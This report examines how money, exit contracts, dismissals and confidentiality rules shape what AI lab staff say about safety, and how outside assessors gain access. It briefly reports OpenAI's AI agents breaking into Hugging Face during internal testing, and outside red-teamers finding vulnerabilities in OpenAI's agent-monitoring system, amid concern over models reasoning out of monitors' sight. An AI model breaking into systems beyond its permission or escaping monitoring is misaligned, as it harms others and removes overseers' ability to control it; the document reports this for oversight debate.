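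Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, thought something similar had happened to whole companies. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that incentives partly determine which views colleagues consider reasonable, so it was unsurprising that labs concluded winning the race to AGI would be good for humanity. That fits the experiment, but nobody has measured how much lab employees' holdings affect their judgement of a test. Some of Anthropic's senior researchers publicly criticised the industry two months before the flotation, when they presumably had a lot to lose.

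### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back equity that its employees had already earned. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who saw the document, reported that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage from Piper's report that the software developer Willison quoted on his blog.

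An OpenAI exit letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a Vox passage reproduced by the blogger Hasnain. Other company documents gave OpenAI broad power to take back equity or stop former employees from selling it. Because OpenAI's shares didn't trade on a stock market, someone excluded from the sales the company arranged might hold equity worth millions of dollars and be unable to turn any of it into cash.

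Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He told Piper about the terms, and her first article appeared in May. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said the provision should never have been in any document, that he hadn't known about it, and that this was one of the few times he had felt genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

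Vox then published company papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo took the leaked documents as a sign that he had known about the clause. A chief executive signs many long legal documents, so his signature doesn't prove that he had read it. It is harder to believe that Kwon didn't know, because his signature was on the exit letter, which stated the condition in plain language.

OpenAI said it would never cancel vested equity and would release former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. Soon afterwards, the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Perhaps some never received the message, while others were free to speak but had nothing they wanted to say.

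OpenAI may never have needed to carry out its threat, because most people wouldn't risk their savings to test it. The secrecy also misled outsiders. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that they had left on good terms, and the former employees weren't allowed to correct that impression.

The following month, 13 current and former lab employees asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, The Hill reported. In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic wrote a similar promise into its safety framework that October. Anthropic's critics had not accused it of threatening vested equity.

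Much less is publicly known about exit contracts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab could still offer a departing employee extra money for her silence. This is less coercive than threatening to take what she has already earned, because she can refuse without losing anything, but if she accepts, the public loses the same information.

### What changes when a lab goes public

Before Anthropic went public, it decided when most employees could sell their shares. In 2025 it offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares held by people with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A company that arranges every sale could in principle leave a critic out of the next one. Once the shares trade on the Nasdaq and an employee's sale restrictions have ended, she no longer needs the company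 to find a buyer.

Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Anthropic wants many of them to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. This is partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely, because employees can't immediately sell shares based on what they learn.

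Such trading plans could benefit an evaluator. Anthropic's prospectus lists its models' harmful and unintended behaviour first among 88 risk factors, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so a serious test failure might well move the share price. A listed company without these plans would have a strong reason to tell as few people as possible about the failure. Anthropic still has to worry about leaks, but it has less reason to fear that people who see the result will trade on it.

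Outside shareholders can't easily force a launch. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Employees who pledge shares to charity also gain votes on certain special questions. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees and founders together can overrule the trust. Staff could use those votes to defend caution, or to weaken the trust when it is trying to defend caution.

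Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could afford to delay a launch by a few weeks. A pause of several years would be much harder to sustain, because the company would have to keep paying for computers it had ordered in the expectation of much higher sales.

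On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An employee who wants to delay a colleague's launch can quote that promise to her manager, but she and her colleagues can also check the value of their shares every trading day. Anthropic has been public only since 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether the promise or the share price will matter more.

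### Who gets promoted, and who gets the computers?

Labs can reward staff with status as well as money. The frominside.ai testimonies include the claim that labs celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. This is plausible, because a new model is a visible achievement with millions of users, while a test that prevents an accident produces no visible result. The claim is hard to check, though, because it rests on impressions of who gets praised.

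Computing budgets are easier to check, because researchers know whether they got what they asked for. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share. Without it, the researchers could run fewer experiments and had fewer results to bring to an argument. Withholding the computing power may still have been defensible if other teams had better uses for the chips, but OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share.

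The evidence on staffing is more mixed. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of future AGI, and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought the company was increasingly marginalising them, but he also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams and could continue similar projects. OpenAI had other people working on the safety of its current models, and that month it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

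Labs don't publish promotion rates for safety staff and model builders, and comparing those rates could mislead if the two groups had different levels of experience. A more informative study would compare the pay and assignments of evaluators two years after they delayed a launch with those of similar colleagues who hadn't delayed one. A lab could do this with its own personnel records. It would probably have few cases, but even ten would give staff better evidence of how the lab treats dissent than a speech would.

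### The fear that a rival will take the lead

An employee who thinks her lab is moving too fast may still not object, because less careful companies might take the lead. Anthropic gave the same reason when it dropped its promise to pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus presents pacing as a matter for the whole industry, and the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to develop better AI.

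Suppose two labs would both prefer that each spend six more months on its next model, but neither would want to wait if the other went ahead. If neither can check what the other is doing, both will probably go ahead. An employee who persuades only her own lab to wait may then do little more than change which lab releases its model first.

But staff at every lab can hear this argument, and they can't all be working for the most careful company. Managers who use it could tell an employee how far ahead they think the lab is and what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they can use it to justify any launch, even by a lab that is already a year ahead. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he warned that thinking of AI as a zero-sum race between countries makes companies more likely to cut corners.

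Talking to staff at other companies can also weaken the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. A letter by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees about military uses of AI accused US officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers wrote that the tactic would work only if they didn't know where the others stood. An employee who learns that a rival's engineers share her doubts still won't know what their executives will do, but she has some reason to doubt that the rival is certain to go ahead.

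### When staff act together

Skilled researchers are scarce, and a lab that loses many at once may struggle to finish its next model. The risk is greater in California, where state law voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. One employee who threatens to leave over a weak safety test may lose her job without getting the test changed, but the threat is more serious when many people make it together.

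| Action | What staff wanted | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven protest at Google, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract and a ban on building warfare technology | About 4,000 signers, under 5% of staff; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract expire and renounced AI weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board's resignation and Altman's return | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Altman returned within days, with a largely new board |
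| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US government support for tools to slow AI development | 1,134 signers at launch, later 1,324 | Several lab leaders signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September 2026 | Stronger safeguards, and help for workers in holding companies to their commitments | No public figure | No publicly known concession |

Project Maven used AI to analyse video from military drones. Only a small minority of Google's employees signed the protest letter, but they wanted Google to end a single contract, which it could afford to lose. The protest ended Google's involvement, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. That may be enough for someone who objects to taking part in work she thinks is wrong, but it would be less satisfying for someone who thinks a technology could kill people whoever builds it.

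The OpenAI letter of November 2023 is the clearest demonstration of staff power at an AI lab. Employees used it to restore Sam Altman as chief executive after the board removed him. The signers threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs. The threat was easy to believe because they could leave together and keep working. Brundage was among the earliest to sign.

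Their reasons were probably mixed. The board had explained little, and staff feared that the company would collapse. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Some may have signed because nearly everyone else had. At least one signer changed their mind after learning more. Refusing would have made an employee stand out more than signing did, so we can't tell from the 700 signatures how many people had weighed the board's case and rejected it.

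Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was much less confrontational. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI replied that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

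Although a chief executive had signed the statement under his own name, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Fear of their employers isn't the only possible explanation, since some may have wanted to avoid online harassment or questions from the press. But if people hesitate to put their names to a statement with that much support from management, a lab shouldn't expect many to sign an objection to its own launch.

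Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, coined the term "pacing", and 394 of her colleagues signed the statement, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers that autumn. They dispute the company's reasons and say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Helping to start a popular cause didn't protect Wang's job, though OpenAI hasn't said that the statement had anything to do with her dismissal.

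The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff's demands are closer to what an ordinary evaluator needs. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that she encouraged people who were staying to think about how to use their leverage. A company might easily agree to "stronger safeguards" in general, but it would find it harder to ignore a request from the whole cyber team to rerun one named test before Thursday.

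Such a group can be small. If ten people run a lab's cyber evaluations and the company can't release a model without their report, their refusal to sign it could delay a launch more effectively than a petition with a thousand signatures. The company could replace them or accept a weaker report, but either would be awkward to explain later. No group of lab employees is publicly known to have refused in this way over a single safety test.

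Staff may not keep this bargaining power for long. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, by the company's count. For now, this may make each remaining engineer more valuable, because each supervises far more work. If models learn to supervise that work, a threat to resign will matter much less, so employees who want stronger rules for safety debates would do better to ask while the company still needs them.

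### Do resignations help the people who stay?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. Being able to leave can also make complaints more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose.

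But exit can also deprive an organisation of its most effective critics, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman began with Nigeria's state railway, whose most demanding customers had switched to lorries. Their complaints stopped, and because the state covered the railway's losses, losing their business gave it little reason to improve.

OpenAI in 2024 seems to be an example of this. Kokotajlo said the safety researchers hadn't coordinated their departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". A company has more time to replace or reassign 14 people who resign one at a time than 14 who threaten to leave together. Each resignation also left the remaining researchers with fewer allies. When Brundage left that October, he told colleagues that some of them had thanked him for being willing to raise concerns. He thought people almost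 always overestimate the downsides of speaking up, but these colleagues had apparently relied on him to do it.

Kokotajlo's own departure instead helped people who left after him speak more freely, because he refused to sign the exit agreement and talked to a journalist. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two years later also seems to have encouraged remaining staff to speak publicly. Hirschman described a similar effect in East Germany in 1989, where the flight of thousands of citizens to the West helped start protests among those who remained.

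Both departures gave colleagues something they could use. Kokotajlo exposed a contract term that the company could remove, and Coxon said openly what many of his colleagues already believed. A researcher who leaves quietly because she is tired of losing arguments does neither, and even a public resignation can backfire if it deters careful people from applying for her job.

Critics who stay can lose influence if nobody expects them to resign. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War and became its tolerated sceptics. Their colleagues could tell themselves they had heard the other side, and because the sceptics never threatened to resign, everyone could predict and discount their objections. A lab's safety researchers could end up in the same position if executives listen politely before every launch and know that none of the researchers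 will leave. Hill's chief executive says few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up.

Hirschman also noticed that an organization can still affect people after they leave it. A parent who takes her child out of a poor state school still lives among the people it educates. A researcher who quits a lab because she thinks its models could kill everyone still faces that danger, so she has reason to leave only if she can do more from outside. That may be true of someone with a general warning about the industry, but it is rarely true of an evaluator who has found a flaw in one test. If she resigns the day before a launch meeting, the people there will have to judge the result without the person who understood the flaw.

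## What may researchers tell outsiders, and who decides?

An evaluator who can't convince her colleagues that a test is weak may want a second opinion from an expert outside the lab. The expert may have seen the same mistake at another company, and has no launch date to meet. But to get useful advice, the evaluator would have to describe an unreleased model, which her employer will usually forbid unless it has approved the conversation.

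### Good reasons for secrecy, and for outside help

Nearly everyone thinks labs should keep some secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's safeguards. Attackers who read a description of an unfixed security flaw know where to look. Details of how a lab designs its models are valuable mainly to competitors, but they can also matter for safety, since a rival that learns of a risky shortcut may feel it has to take it.

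People do try to steal this information. Free Press Journal mentioned the 2026 arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Sharing secrets with an outsider, even a trustworthy one, also gives thieves a second target. METR, a non-profit that tests models for several labs, disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

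Safety researchers reply that colleagues who built a system together tend to miss the same problems. OpenAI accepted this in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside assessors. In a pilot that OpenAI and METR described in October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

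The conflict is hardest to resolve when outsiders need to check what a lab wants to keep secret. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehavior. Some newer designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To judge whether a lab could still monitor such a model, an outsider would want to know how it works, which is what the lab least wants to reveal.

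### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak studied how to monitor chains of thought. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on the same problem and on alignment evaluations. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Before joining OpenAI, all three had helped researchers from several labs write a paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning.

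The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal story of 22 October, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak its technical contact. Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help read the records, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

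Greenblatt had also drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. By then, he says, OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

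On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang. They asked these three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

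When the news came out on 1 October, OpenAI said three people, whom it didn't name, had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees. They denied leaking anything to The Information and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

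OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said they were finalising contracts with assessors and agreed that the whole industry had to commit to keeping models monitorable. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was.

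| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They had spoken up about safety or worked closely with outsiders | They had broken clear policies on sensitive information | Disputed |
| Did they leak to The Information? | No, and the article harmed their own work | It investigated a leak, but its statements name no source | Source unknown; Greenblatt also denies it |
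| Was contact with METR a reason? | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | It did not link the dismissals to METR | Disputed |
| Did Signal matter? | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited their disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic precaution | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the sole reason | Use undisputed; importance unknown |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself | Access undisputed; OpenAI's objection unknown |
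| Did OpenAI explain its reasons? | Only orally, with no details | It keeps individual cases private | The further breach remains unknown |

The known facts fit more than one explanation for the dismissals. All three had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI tolerated criticism from its staff, but Korbak was also one of its louder critics when it dismissed him. Signing the "Pacing the Frontier" statement can't by itself explain the dismissals, because hundreds of their colleagues signed it too.

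Disappearing messages don't settle the question either, because someone leaking secrets would have a reason to use them, and so would someone trying to protect a sensitive investigation from hackers. If the conversations were harmless, the researchers no longer have the record that could have shown it.

The researchers have described OpenAI's motive in slightly different ways. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, but he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. After the Journal's account appeared, Balesni said part of him wished it had been only a badly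 run investigation by paranoid people short of sleep, The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported. It is a real possibility that OpenAI sincerely but wrongly believed the three had leaked something.

OpenAI's treatment of the other employees it questioned would be better evidence. The researchers' account would be more credible if someone who never criticised the company had used Signal in the same way and kept their job, and OpenAI's account would be more credible if equally outspoken colleagues had followed the rules and kept theirs. The board could let an independent investigator read the files and publish a conclusion without revealing the company's secrets.

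### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had spent time there before moving to reasoning research.

Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, with three outside researchers. He said OpenAI had used it as a pretext for dismissing him and was actually unhappy that he had taken concerns about its security to the board. OpenAI told The New York Times that raising those concerns had not led to his dismissal.

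In each case, OpenAI investigated a leak, dismissed people who worked on safety and had contact with outside researchers, and denied that their concerns were the reason. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action it fired him for, so others could argue about whether sharing that document was serious enough. Mowshowitz thinks giving him that explanation made the company look worse and may have influenced how it handled the dismissals in 2026. If so, OpenAI learned to say less, which may have protected it from criticism but told its remaining staff less about the rules.

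Two disputed episodes in two and a half years can't show that OpenAI uses leak investigations against critics. Outsiders would rarely hear about an employee who leaked something, admitted it and left quietly.

### Why unclear rules keep people quiet

OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. Both could be true, because a clear general rule against sharing secrets might not tell an employee which records he may discuss with an investigator the company has invited in.

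Suppose an evaluator who still works at OpenAI wants to ask an outside assessor whether a strange result looks like a fault in her test. She knows that the company dismissed three colleagues, but not why. It might have been the app they used, the subject they discussed, the person they talked to or something unrelated to any conversation. Her safest choice is not to ask. That would be true even if OpenAI had an excellent reason for the dismissals that it couldn't disclose, because she still wouldn't know what it was.

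Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party repeating what friends told him, and OpenAI says spirited, critical debates about safety happen there every day. Without a survey, nobody outside can say how widespread the fear is. Wang has the more specific worry that employees may be too afraid to tell the new assessors what is really going on.

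Some fear of this kind is useful. A lab wants its staff to be afraid of giving away model weights, and it would have more leaks if it never punished them. But when a rule is vague, a conscientious evaluator will keep quiet even about things it allows, while someone determined to leak a secret probably knows it is forbidden and does it anyway.

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's statements of support for open debate can do little to reassure staff, since the company would have said the same things whatever its motive. He thinks staff need to see that colleagues who speak out don't suffer for it. He accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence about the three. Those reasons don't prevent it from publishing better rules for everyone else.

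### What a clear rule would contain

A usable rule would cover who may share what, with whom, after whose approval, and what happens when somebody gets it wrong. For an outside review of a security incident, an invented lab might write:

- Anyone on the incident team may show the assessors test results and records of what the AI agents did. Nobody may share model weights, design details or unfixed flaws in another company's systems.
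- Staff may talk to six named assessors, in person or on the lab's own messaging system, and may not use personal phones.
- For anything the lists don't cover, a named reviewer who has no part in the launch will answer in writing within one working day. If she refuses, she will give a reason, and the employee may appeal to the head of safety.
- An employee who shares too much by accident and reports it within a day will keep her job. This doesn't protect anyone who deliberately shares forbidden material or hides a mistake.

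The reviewer's independence matters because a manager who wants to launch on Thursday could otherwise block a conversation that might delay the launch. The time limit matters because an evaluator with a doubt about the launch needs permission to discuss it before Thursday.

Such lists would need frequent revision, since new models produce secrets nobody thought to list, and a nervous company might forbid discussion of almost everything. But even a strict list would tell the evaluator what she could safely discuss. OpenAI said in its October statement that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If it defined these in writing, staff could tell whether they include accidentally opening an executive's email and reporting it at once, as Wang says she did.

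Such a confidentiality rule has limits. OpenAI already says in its policy on raising concerns that employees may report to government agencies and that nobody may retaliate against them.

### Bringing the outsiders in

A lab can let outsiders investigate it instead of deciding what each employee may disclose. Their findings can also affect debate at other labs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records for a short investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and METR published a detailed report in late August. Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, told the Journal that reading the report had shaken him, and he resigned days later.

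On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Both companies have since let evaluators in or signed agreements to do so, but on different terms.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-level access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would show the information to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, except about some subjects, such as how its models are built.

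This gives Anthropic employees a fairly clear rule. They may talk to METR unless the subject is on a list of exceptions. METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

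Readers of an outside assessment may still have to take much of it on trust. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. It had the right to remove anything from the report that wasn't already public, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October, though the assessment may have run under different terms.

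METR was able to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. That is much better than a report that doesn't disclose its omissions. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't argue for a different interpretation of evidence they haven't seen.

OpenAI's contracts came later and give narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR as one of the company's four assessors, so OpenAI didn't use the dismissals to end that relationship. The three researchers had feared it would. METR will do two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reported. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study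 whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and it is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would give assessors much less access than it had promised, and there is some support for that fear. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether they may see anything more, and can ask them to remove non-public information from their report.

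Several other terms protect Transluce's independence. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, apart from the computing and equipment it uses there. It will say publicly what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some directors can read the parts withheld from the public.

But Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and several employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued for keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. If the companies do that, outsiders will learn less about the models that most worry staff than about any others. One argument for the restriction is that a detailed report could reveal an unreleased product to competitors, but a short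 statement of whether the assessors found a serious problem would reveal much less.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said employees help assessors notice what they are missing. For example, a tester might mention over lunch that everyone distrusts a particular score, which the assessors would not learn from any document they would think to request.

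OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It has a process for giving assessors an official statement about anything they learn informally. That seems sensible, because informal remarks may be wrong. But unapproved employees still can't talk to Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing. Approving whole teams in advance would let their members speak without drawing attention to themselves.

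Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in at all, but said the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange broader access in early 2027. The access Transluce gets then will be a better test of the promise than the initial six-week pilot.

### What staff may publish

Researchers can also inform outsiders by publishing their work, and labs have become more cautious about letting them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Current and former staff said the company had become reluctant to release papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini model look bad compared with theirs.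 A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind didn't block papers about security flaws.

Google has a commercial reason for this. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. A delay can also give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But after a six-month delay, a paper about a model's faults may appear when most people have stopped using the model. Reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is harder to defend on safety grounds, because customers and regulators would most want to see those results.

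AI labs have continued to limit what researchers can share since then, including researchers from outside the company. METR wanted to share findings from the three-week study of OpenAI's monitoring system, but OpenAI removed some of them. Before that, OpenAI's own economists had reportedly struggled to publish work on job losses. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 also began with a paper.

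Labs still publish a lot of safety research, and sometimes they can share a way of checking for a problem without revealing the design that might cause it. OpenAI has released the tests it uses to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Anyone can now criticise those tests or try them on another model. But an outsider would need to read Astra's raw chain of thought to run them fully on that model, and Transluce had to negotiate special access to it.

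## Do reporting channels and whistleblower laws help?

An evaluator who can't persuade her manager that a test is too weak can file a formal report inside the company or go to a regulator. Whistleblower laws are supposed to protect her job if she does. But in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They added that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

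In 2024, no US law required AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks. An evaluator who thought a week was too short for that testing therefore couldn't name a law her company was breaking, as an accountant can when she finds that her company is hiding losses.

### What the signers asked for

The signers asked AI companies to do four things:

- Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never punish such criticism by holding back vested pay or equity.
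- Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also take concerns to the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

Companies have done most about the agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed in 2024.

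The request for anonymous reporting is partly met. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had set up an anonymous "integrity hotline" by the time the letter appeared. But callers must still trust the company that runs it, and Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that he and the other signers wanted a process that would work without that trust. California and the European Union have since created ways to report to directors and regulators. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic come closest to being the independent organisation, since employees may talk to them about many risks, but the arrangement wasn't designed to take complaints from former employees.

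It is harder to say whether labs have a culture of open criticism. Many employees now criticise the industry under their own names, but OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026 have reportedly frightened some colleagues.

No leading lab is publicly known to have accepted the last request. Companies have an understandable reason to refuse, since an employee would decide for herself that the other routes had failed, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one exists.

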